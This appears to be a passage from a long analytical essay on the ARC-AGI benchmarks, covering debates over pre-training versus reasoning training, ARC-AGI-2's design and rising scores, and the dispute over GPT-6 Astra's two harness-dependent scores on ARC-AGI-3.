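GPT-4.5 solved about twice as many ARC-AGI-1 tasks as GPT-4o, but the difference was only five tasks in 100 and might be chance. o3-mini, which OpenAI had designed to be small and cheap, scored 25 points higher than GPT-4.5. The organisers put the cost per task at $0.41 for o3-mini and $0.29 for GPT-4.5, so o3-mini's higher score did not come from vastly higher spending. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini both cost about one cent per task, and Grok 3 Mini scored three times as high.

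The ARC-AGI-2 scores provide very little evidence on this question. The semi-private set has 120 tasks, so one task is worth 0.8%, and almost every model scored near zero whether it reasoned or not. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* reports a score of 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did not reason at length. That is higher than o3-mini's score and the same as R1's in June. GPT-4.5 scored 0.0%, which shows that it could not do these tasks but does not show that reasoning training would have helped.

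Chollet seems to have been right about pre-training. OpenAI made a model considerably larger than GPT-4, and it scored far below o3. An even larger model might do better, since this is only one data point, but reasoning training was by far the cheaper way to raise the score.

But Chollet's claim about "compute" is too broad. Ryan Greenblatt and Jeremy Berman had both reached 50% or more by applying computation to existing models at test time, without retraining them. Their results show that existing language models could do much more on ARC than the models' direct answers suggested, though Chollet could call the software Greenblatt and Berman wrote a new idea.

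### The same model with reasoning on and off

A gap in scores between different models has many possible explanations. In principle, it would be better to test one model with and without long reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, can work either way. According to The Decoder, it scored zero on ARC-AGI-2 with thinking off, and models with basic chain-of-thought reasoning, including Claude 3.7 with thinking on, scored between zero and one per cent. The test was too hard to measure any difference between the two modes.

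Tests at several levels of effort are more useful. They vary how much the same model reasons, though they don't turn reasoning off. The three settings of o1 used an average of 7,000, 13,000 and 22,000 tokens per task, and scored 20.5%, 31% and 35% on ARC-AGI-1. The released o3 went from 41% at low effort to 60.8% at high effort. In 2026, the effect on the same benchmark was much smaller for DeepSeek's V4 Flash. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives it 84% at low effort and 89% at the maximum, for two cents a task. On ARC-AGI-2, the extra effort raised its score more, from 46% to 61.4%.

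DeepSeek's model at low effort beat o3-preview's 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at a tiny fraction of the price. The ability to do this was already in the model's weights, so a high score no longer requires heavy test-time compute. The improvement could have come from better reasoning training, better pre-training, or a lot of practice on ARC-like puzzles, which had been public for years by then.

Even a perfect comparison of a model with reasoning switched on and off would not separate the effects of pre-training from those of reasoning training. Switching reasoning off only stops the model from writing out its thoughts, and does not undo any training Anthropic or DeepSeek gave it to reason. ARC Prize lists Claude 3.7 without thinking as a "base LLM" next to GPT-4.5, but the label describes how the model answers, not how Anthropic trained it.

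Comparing a model before and after reasoning training would be better. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI industry research firm, says OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. If so, the rise from 5% to 35% did not come from a larger pre-trained model. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed this, and the comparison still mixes two changes, because o1 had new training and also wrote far more before answering than GPT-4o did.

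The effects of pre-training are also becoming harder to separate from those of reasoning training. In January 2025, ARC Prize expected developers to generate training data with reasoning models, check it, and use it to train later models. A model pre-trained on such data gets some reasoning training in the process. So if a base model from 2026 does well on ARC, its size might not be the reason.

To settle this, a laboratory would have to take pre-trained models of several sizes, give each the same reasoning training, and test each on ARC before and after that training, using the same number of tokens. No laboratory has published such an experiment. The experiment would also test Amodei's idea that reinforcement learning works only once the underlying model is good enough. If he is right, pre-training and reasoning training multiply each other's effects, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage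 of o3's score came from each.

### The strong and the weak scaling claims

o3 counts against the strong scaling claim, that training larger models of the same kind on more data is enough. But o3 is not the main evidence, since a success by one method doesn't prove that another would fail. The main evidence is that GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick did so badly when smaller reasoning models did better. A general intelligence should be able to solve puzzles that most adults can solve, and pre-training alone was making very slow progress towards that. None of this means that pre-training was useless. Every successful language model on the list began with it, including R1-Zero.

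o3 supports the weak scaling claim, that more compute keeps producing more general ability as developers add new methods. The allowance for new methods usually makes this claim too easy to defend, but in this case Patel's friends had named the methods in advance. They had expected success within a couple of years, and o3 arrived in six months.

This support is limited because ARC tasks suit reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. An ARC answer is a grid that is either right or wrong. SemiAnalysis notes that o1 gained most in areas with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. According to The Decoder, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, observed that o1 was no better than GPT-4o, and sometimes worse, at things like writing style. So o3 is good evidence that scaling reinforcement learning produces more ability on checkable problems,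 but weaker evidence that it produces general ability.

Both camps could claim the result without contradicting each other because they were arguing against different views. Chollet was disputing the view that pre-training would be enough, and o3 needed something else. But o3 was also a language model that kept improving with more computation, which supported OpenAI's researchers against people who thought language models had reached their limit.

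Chollet's view held up less well on difficulty, which had been the main disagreement in June 2024. He had told Patel that the missing part was hard and not at all obvious. OpenAI released a first version of it three months later, DeepSeek published its own four months after that, and by June 2025 ARC Prize reported that every major laboratory was using chain-of-thought reasoning. Later laboratories could copy the idea, which is easier than having it, and DeepMind had apparently been working on something similar since at least 2023, so the work may have taken longer than it looked from outside. But nobody had to abandon language models to do it, and the companies that had scaled them up were the first to make it work.

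## ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025: design and the rise from 3% to 95%

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after o3-preview's high scores on the first version. The format stayed the same, but the rules were harder to work out. At its medium setting, the o3 model that OpenAI released that spring solved about 3% of the hidden puzzles. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed 95% for a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

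### When the organisers planned it

The organisers were planning ARC-AGI-2 before OpenAI announced o3, although they released it soon afterwards. Chollet and colleagues write that they started developing it in late 2021, and Vahdati and colleagues say it was announced in 2022. Chollet talked about a second version in June 2024, and the organisers began trying out puzzles on people in November 2024, a few weeks before the o3 announcement.

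The 2021 date comes from the organisers' own account, written years later, and the 2022 date is second-hand. Chollet's remark in June 2024 is better evidence because he made it before anyone outside OpenAI knew about o3.

Some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are newer than the 2021 plan for the benchmark. In its list of changes, ARC Prize said it had studied how AI reasoning systems behaved and then designed new tasks to challenge them. These tasks can't date from 2021, because OpenAI's first reasoning model came out in September 2024. Others were unused puzzles from earlier versions.

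### What makes the puzzles harder

The organisers removed every evaluation puzzle that any entry in the 2020 contest had solved, since those entries had mostly relied on brute-force search. The new puzzles generally have larger grids and more objects, and each draws on more ideas. Chollet and colleagues describe four kinds of difficulty, each with an example:

- **Several rules at once.** The solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each one into the hole of the same shape.
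- **Steps that depend on earlier steps.** The solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the last one went.
- **Rules that depend on context.** The solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of a shape's outline decides which side.
- **Symbols that the puzzle defines.** Some objects stand for something else, and the solver has to work out what.

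Puzzle e3721c99 illustrates the use of symbols. In a simplified version, the top of the input grid has three rectangles: a red one with one hole, a green one with two and a blue one with three. Below them are grey blobs of different shapes and sizes, also with holes. In the output, the blobs with two holes have turned green and those with three have turned blue.

The rectangles are a key, like the one on a map. The rule is to count a blob's holes, find the rectangle with the same number and give the blob that rectangle's colour. The key changes between demonstrations, so blobs with two holes turn green in the first and yellow in the second. The test grid can use colours and numbers of holes that neither demonstration contained, and a person who has understood the key will have little trouble with them.

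The reasoning systems that ARC Prize tested on the real puzzle tried symmetry, mirroring and other transformations. Some recognised which elements were connected, but none treated the symbols as having meaning.

Brute-force search has trouble with this puzzle because there are too many programs to try. A solution takes five steps: separate the blobs, count holes, find the matching rectangle, read its colour and apply it. A library of 100 operations allows 10 billion chains of that length. The program that won the 2020 contest scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Some of that fall was guaranteed, because the organisers had removed every puzzle the program was known to solve. They had not filtered the puzzles against o3 in the same way, but the released version of o3 still fell from 53% to 3.0% at its medium setting.

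### How well people did

Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who worked alone at computers in a conference room in 90-minute sessions. They paid each person $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for every puzzle solved. The participants had a wide range of occupations, and those with experience in programming, mathematics or puzzles did not do clearly better than the rest.

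Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and a puzzle went into the evaluation sets only if at least two of them solved it. Humans are said to score 100% because of this rule, which shows that ordinary people can solve every puzzle but not that any one person solved them all. The rule also lets through some difficult puzzles. A puzzle that only 30% of people could solve would still pass about three times in four if eight people tried it.

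The average person scored much lower. At the launch, ARC Prize put the figure at 60% without explaining how it was calculated. The later paper by Chollet and colleagues reports that people completed 75% of attempts when the results are grouped by puzzle, and solved 66% of the individual test grids they tried. Across everything tested, including puzzles the organisers later rejected, the success rate was 62%. A machine that scores 70% therefore beats the average person by most of these measures but is still well short of the panel's 100%.

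In the launch figures, the average person scored 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles and 60% on the new ones, while ARC Prize estimated that o3-preview at its lower setting would drop from 75.7% to about 4%. People did take at least five times as long on the new puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* gives averages of 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second, though Chollet and colleagues put the second figure at 2.7 minutes.

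The organisers also used the human results to make the three evaluation sets equally hard. Each has 120 puzzles, and average human accuracy differs between them by no more than one percentage point. This fixed a problem with the first version, whose public puzzles had been easier than its private ones. A score on one set should now predict the score on another, unless the system has already seen the puzzles.

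### The scores

In June 2025, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* called ARC-AGI-2 "completely unsolved" and concluded, "very confidently", that AGI still needed new ideas. ARC Prize had tested reasoning systems from every major laboratory, and all had done badly. Within thirteen months, at least two commercial models had scored over 90%. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, which gives no exact score. The other was a model from Anthropic, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

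The table gives the main results. Scores are for the semi-private set unless noted, and a dash means no cost was reported.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | o3-preview, 6 samples | about 4% | $200 | ARC Prize, estimated from partial results |
| May 2025 | Released o3, medium | 3.0% | – | ARC Prize |
| November 2025 | NVARC, offline contest | 24.0% | $0.20 | ARC Prize, private set |
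| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's software with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's software with GPT-5.2 | 75% | under $8 | Poetiq, public set |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | – | Vahdati and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Johan Land's system | 72.9% | $38.90 | Vahdati and colleagues |
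| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 | ARC Prize's leaderboard |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% | "negligible" | The Algorithmic Bridge |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 90.4% | – | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | – | OpenAI |

Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, so the difference between 3% and 4% isn't meaningful, and the rise effectively started from zero. Small differences at the top aren't reliable either. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are only five or six puzzles apart out of 120, and OpenAI reported its own model's score.

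At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5 also did better on the public puzzles, solving about 95% of them compared with 90.4% of the semi-private ones. The two sets are equally hard for people, so the model may have seen some of the public puzzles or discussions of them during training. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Using scores up to February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues argue that every type of system loses half to two-thirds of its score between the first version and the second, which they take as a sign of a basic weakness in combining rules. They add that commercial models narrow the gap only by spending orders of magnitude more. This was a fair description of most systems in 2025, but it doesn't fit their own figures for Gemini 3 Deep Think. That model scored over 96% on the first version at $7.17 a task and 84.6% on the second at $13.62, so it lost about an eighth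 of its score and cost less than twice as much. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored only seven points lower on the second version than on the first.

### Loops that propose, check and refine

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on that year's contest, describes the "refinement loop" as the year's main theme. A system proposes a solution, checks it against the demonstrations, uses the errors to improve it, and repeats this until the solution gets every demonstration right. In the puzzle with the holes, a program that always coloured two-hole blobs green would fail the second demonstration. The loop would show the wrong output to the model, which could then look for what differed between the two grids.

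Jeremy Berman had used a loop of this kind in 2024 to improve Python programs. In 2025 he had the model write its solutions as instructions in ordinary language instead. Another entrant, E. Pang, stayed with Python but had the system collect useful pieces of code in a library, so that later searches could start from them.

ARC Prize made the clearest measurement of what a refinement loop adds when it tested Gemini 3 Pro with and without software from Poetiq, a start-up that built such loops for other companies' models. The software raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31, about 38 times as much. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a task.

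According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), Poetiq also applied the method to models from OpenAI and xAI, so it doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. But the software was made for these puzzles. Chollet and colleagues note that all the loops they had seen were specific to one domain, though they expected general versions to work wherever answers can be checked.

A better model made the same approach stronger and cheaper. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq reached 75% on the public set with GPT-5.2 for under $8 a task, after changing its prompt and code. Poetiq thought GPT-5.2's highest reasoning setting was probably cheaper than the next one down because it reached correct answers sooner. Poetiq reported this result itself, and the puzzles were public, so it isn't directly comparable with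 the 54%.

Johan Land's system combined several models and scored 72.9%. It cost $38.90 a task, the most of any 2026 system with a published cost, and a single commercial product soon beat it.

### Models that needed no extra software

ARC Prize had predicted in December 2025 that companies would build refinement into their own models, and it found signs that they had started. In its reasoning on one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its answer might not meet all the constraints, then checked it. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for much longer, wrote 138,000 tokens on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro had solved with 96. The extra checking was unnecessary on that puzzle, but it may help on harder ones.

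Two months later, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, almost 12 points more than Land's system, at about a third of the cost. After that, the leading scores came from models that laboratories sold for general use. This matters to the argument about scaling because a programmer who writes software for one kind of puzzle may supply much of the intelligence himself, as Chollet had warned in 2019. That objection is weaker for a general model, though its developers can still put knowledge of the puzzles into its training.

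Long reasoning doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement. ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort, and it scored 88.3% at the lower one and 90.4% at the higher. The lower level still involves a lot of reasoning, but its score was more than double what Claude Opus 4.5 had achieved eight months earlier, so the model itself had evidently improved. The scores don't show whether this improvement came from a larger model, more reinforcement learning or practice on similar puzzles. Practice is a real possibility, because ARC Prize had already found signs that Gemini 3 had learned the ARC format.

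### The offline contest of 2025

None of these commercial models could enter the main contest, ARC Prize 2025, which ran from March to November. Entries had to run offline on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors and had 12 hours for 240 puzzles, or three minutes and about 20 cents of computing per puzzle. The grand prize, now $700,000, again required a score of 85% on the private set.

The contest drew 1,455 teams, and none came close. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03%, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. The next two entries scored less than 7%. The ARChitects' 2024 system had scored about 3% on the new puzzles, so the top scores were still considerable progress on very modest hardware.

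NVARC improved on the ARChitects' 2024 system and kept its test-time training. The team's main addition was synthetic practice puzzles, and Vahdati and colleagues report that it used 103,000 of them. They take the winners' dependence on such data as evidence that AI reasoning is still tied to what a system has already learned. NVARC also added parts of a very small network called the Tiny Recursive Model.

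The ARChitects switched to a different kind of language model. Their 2024 model wrote the output grid one piece at a time, so an early mistake was hard to undo. The new one fills in hidden parts of the grid and then revises its answer, which suits a puzzle where the top left corner may depend on the bottom right. Chollet and colleagues also count this as a refinement loop, along with test-time training, where the loop improves the model's weights.

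Two of the prizewinning papers went much further and used no pre-training. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million parameters. It starts with a guess at the output grid and improves it up to 16 times, updating a set of internal notes on the problem between improvements. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It looks for the shortest description of that puzzle, on the theory that a short description has to capture the rule. Each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

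| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | 20–34% | 4% |

These networks are evidence that a system can solve some ARC puzzles with almost no stored knowledge. They lost most of their advantage on ARC-AGI-2, where CompressARC's score of 4% is below the level that Chollet and colleagues consider meaningful.

### Commercial and offline scores

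Scores on the two leaderboards rose together in 2024 but diverged in 2025. By December, Claude Opus 4.5, without any special software, was 13 points ahead of NVARC, and by February 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think was 60 points ahead.

Higher spending explains part of the gap. Opus 4.5 cost 11 times as much per puzzle as NVARC, and Deep Think 68 times as much. According to ARC Prize, the grand prize required a cost of no more than about $2.50 a puzzle. Opus 4.5 met that limit but solved fewer than half as many puzzles as the prize required. The contest results therefore show what small open systems could do for about 20 cents a puzzle in 2025, but they are little evidence of whether large models generalise better. Nobody ran a large commercial model within the contest's limits, or NVARC's method on a budget of $13 a puzzle.

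Even so, the results fit the weak scaling claim better than they fit ARC Prize's June 2025 conclusion that new ideas were needed. Six months later, ARC Prize wrote that the remaining gap in accuracy on the first two versions was "primarily bottlenecked by engineering", and that only the gap in efficiency still needed new science. The best verified score was then 54%, and results over the following months supported its claim about accuracy.

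They may have been too pessimistic about efficiency, if efficiency means money. Human testing cost the organisers $17 a puzzle, although they thought $2 to $5 would be enough. Gemini 3 Deep Think already cost less than $17 a puzzle, and The Algorithmic Bridge calls GPT-5.6 Sol's cost negligible. But Chollet's 2019 formula measures efficiency by how much information a system needs to learn a skill, and NVARC's 103,000 practice puzzles provided far more information than the short tutorial that people in the conference room received.

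## ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026: interactive games and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra's score

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out by playing what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win, whereas the solver of an ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gets all the evidence at the start and knows that the answer is a grid. No commercial model scored more than 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one version of the testing software and 99.9% with another, and people disagree about which figure measures the model.

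### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. The game waits for the player to act, so fast reflexes are no advantage. People see a coloured picture, while language models get the same grid as text.

The game LP85 has coloured tiles on horizontal tracks and a vertical loop. The player clicks to move them, but moving the loop to shift one tile can disturb another. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked out that it should first move the lower tile one step to the right, where the loop wouldn't disturb it. Someone who knew the rules could probably find that move quickly. But players aren't even told that the tiles move, so they have to click on things, watch what changes and guess what the designer wanted.

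Each game has several levels. The first is a tutorial that random moves sometimes finish (the chance is 1 in 355 in the game LS20). Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, and ARC Prize tried to make sure that random play would almost never finish them.

The organisers also tested whether their games were different enough from one another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test is a practical version of Chollet's 2019 idea of using program length to measure what a solver already knows.

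The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for the contest. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, argues that companies had trained models on so many ARC-like puzzles, deliberately or not, that the models no longer needed to adapt much to solve the first two versions. Most of the new games are therefore hidden and have different mechanics from the public ones.

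### How the scoring makes progress look sudden

ARC Prize counts how many actions a player takes, and thinking time doesn't affect the score. For each level a model finishes, the organisers divide the number of actions the human took by the number the model took and square the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for a third.

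To save money, the organisers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. The 1% score in their example is therefore very unlikely in an official test, because a model that slow would usually run out of actions and score zero.

These rules can turn steady improvement into a sudden jump. In the invented example below, each new model finishes one more level of a five-level game and gets closer to the number of actions a human takes.

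| Model | Levels finished | Actions compared with the human | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 times as many | 1.3% |
| Second | 3 | 3 times as many | 4.4% |
| Third | 4 | twice as many | 16.7% |
| Fourth | 5 | the same number | 100% |

A model can score near zero on ARC-AGI-3 and still have a fair amount of ability, so a sudden rise in scores is weak evidence that the underlying ability rose suddenly. Someone who saw only the scores would think that the first three models could hardly play and that the fourth was a breakthrough.

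ARC Prize changed some of the scoring rules within a month of the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rules, under which the human baseline was set by the second-best of ten first-time players and no level could score above 100%. By 20 April, the organisers were using the median of the people who had finished the level. They also gave a model some extra credit for taking fewer actions than the human baseline. This credit could make up for a slow level in the same game, but a game's total score could not exceed 100%.

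Both changes make a high score easier to get, but they made little difference at the time because every model scored near zero. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the first published list with 0.37%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the revised one with 0.50%.

### How well people play

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games. It tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, with ten people trying each game, and kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% figure doesn't show how well a typical person does.

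OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. That is plausible because, under the scoring rules, a player who finished four levels out of five and took a quarter more actions than the human baseline would score only about 43%. The Algorithmic Bridge's statement that humans reliably score above 90% is hard to reconcile with this estimate, and probably confuses being able to finish a game with finishing it efficiently.

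Critics objected that the organisers had compared machines with unusually good players. This was a reasonable complaint about the launch rules, which used the second-best of ten players. It still partly applies to the revised rules, because each level's median excludes people who gave up on it. If four people out of ten finish a level, ARC Prize uses the third-fastest of them, who did better than most of the people who tried.

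Chollet replied online that the testers, about 500 people, were hardly an elite. He said that many were unemployed or underemployed and that they were not Stanford graduate students. He added that the formula was adapted from a standard measure in robotics and was meant to discount brute force. His reply doesn't address the organisers' choice to compare models with the more successful testers, although a test of whether machines can match competent people needs some choice of that kind.

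### What Chollet said a rapid rise would mean

Semafor reports that Chollet told Fast Company, while the best models still scored below 1%, that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. Semafor's paraphrase gives no figure or deadline. The statement as reported is more generous than his answers to Dwarkesh Patel in 2024, because it sets no condition on how the model was trained.

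He also argued on X that if AGI is possible, a true AGI will eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, because ordinary people can. This implies that solving the games is necessary for AGI, but not that it is sufficient.

The rise came within six months. These are the scores on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's own software.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
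| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | over $10,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | close to $20,000 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,098 |

The first score isn't strictly comparable with the others. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited the model to pass notes to itself from one turn to the next. The organisers did not retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000.

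The squared formula makes the rise in scores look steeper than it was, but it doesn't account for all of it, because models also began to finish games that no model had finished before. GPT-5.6 Sol was the first commercial model to finish one in an official test. It usually figured out how a game worked but then failed to combine what it had learned into a long plan. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished five more games, four of them at least as efficiently as the human baseline. In some games, it translated the task into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

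Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games was public, so it could have trained the model on similar ones. The Decoder mentions some evidence for this from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on one genre of game, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Some of the difference may also come from ARC-AGI-3's scoring, which enlarges gains.

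### The Duke test

The dispute over Astra's score concerns its harness, the software that feeds a model the task, stores its notes and passes on its actions. ARC Prize decided at launch that official tests would use as little of this software as possible, because it wanted to measure the model rather than the programmer who wrote the harness.

The organisers supported this decision with an experiment. They paid researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built one that let a model write Python code to search and process the record of its own moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 with the Duke harness and zero without it. On another game, BP35, the model scored zero either way.

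The Decoder describes this as a fall from 97.1% on a known game to zero on an unfamiliar one. The organisers concluded that success with a specially built harness does not carry over to new games. But TR87 is not one of the three games the paper says the researchers worked on. Unless they had seen the variant some other way, the harness worked on one new game and failed on another, which is much weaker evidence for the organisers' conclusion.

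The result shows that the text format did not hold Opus 4.6 back on TR87, since the model could play the game almost perfectly in that format. It also suggests that Opus 4.6 had trouble keeping track of what had happened so far, because the Duke harness mainly helped with that.

### What the two harnesses do

OpenAI made a similar complaint about memory on 29 July 2026. With ARC Prize's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier actions and notes on the next turn but not the private chain of thought behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every move.

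The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 grids. The sixth level of one public game alone takes about 50 actions, so a model could easily lose the record of how it had solved the earlier levels.

OpenAI changed two settings that it also uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between turns. The other, called compaction, summarises a long record so that the model can continue from the summary. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

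The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the models played different games, since Anthropic's score was on the semi-private set. It is unclear which set is harder, because *ARC-AGI-3* calls the hidden games significantly more difficult, while ARC Prize's current testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

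Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He said harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still off limits, but general settings were fair if the company had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and all its customers could use them. He recognised that allowing such settings would make models from different companies harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

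He said this about five weeks before OpenAI released Astra, so he didn't change the rule in response to Astra's score. The change departs from the launch policy of giving every model the same interface, but it is easier to reconcile with that policy's purpose, which was to keep out help designed for these particular games.

### Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize had already tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's settings to preserve the model's private reasoning and compact long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort.

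| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With more reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions to finish a game, which made the tests cheaper. More reasoning also raised the score a lot with the Standard harness but barely changed it with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because extra reasoning helps more when a model has to work out the game again on every turn than when it keeps its earlier conclusions.

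*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, draws the opposite conclusion from the same tests. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort without the adapter. The article concludes that the adapter contributed more to the score than reasoning did, and that OpenAI achieved 99.9% with an assembled system rather than the model it sells.

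Astra's 62.7% is the better score to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.16%, because it comes from the same minimal interface that ARC Prize offers to every company. TNW admits that its launch coverage, like that of many others, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and so counted the change of harness as an improvement in the model. The Standard harness also let Astra write down anything for later use, and choosing what to write down is arguably part of learning a game.

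Other companies' results also suggest that the harness matters a lot. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 finished every level and scored 99.95% with its software, and TNW says the same model cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. Strands was advertising its own product, and it presumably used the public games, since ARC Prize keeps the others hidden. *ARC-AGI-3* had warned that scores on the public games prove little, and the organisers published a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. But if the Strands software contained no special knowledge of the games, Opus 5 was a much better player in July than its official score suggested, and Astra's lead over it was smaller.

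The argument for accepting the 99.9% score is that the adapter contained nothing about the games. It didn't give Astra the rules, suggest a strategy or choose its moves. It let the model keep its earlier reasoning, as every human tester could. TNW itself notes that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. A person who forgot her reasoning after each move and had only her notes would also play worse, and nobody would treat her score as a measure of how well she could learn.

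The adapter can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help in July and reached 38.3%, while Astra never fell below 96%. These scores come from different sets of games, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of nearly 60 points. Astra was evidently much better than its predecessor with either harness.

So 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The 99.9% score is better evidence of whether a system built on a language model can learn an unfamiliar game, which is closer to the question Chollet built the benchmark to answer. ARC Prize now reports the two scores separately, under a policy reviewed by a three-member academic panel. The panel includes Melanie Mitchell, who had criticised the benchmark's name and its human baseline.

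### Astra compared with people

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). The capped score doesn't reflect most of this lead, because a model that only matched the human baseline on every level would also get 100%.

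ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. This looks a lot like what Chollet means by program synthesis, although the model wrote the rules itself, without a separate search program.

Astra still cost far more than a person. Its 55 games cost $18,817, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished, or at most about $21 a game.

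ARC Prize's policy still caps the cost of a semi-private test at $10,000. Every Astra run in the table exceeded that. In 2024, the organisers used the same limit to decide which of o3-preview's two scores led their public leaderboard, so they have not applied it consistently. This time the exception helped OpenAI, although leaving Astra out would have made the leaderboard much less informative.

### OpenAI's claims and its changing figures

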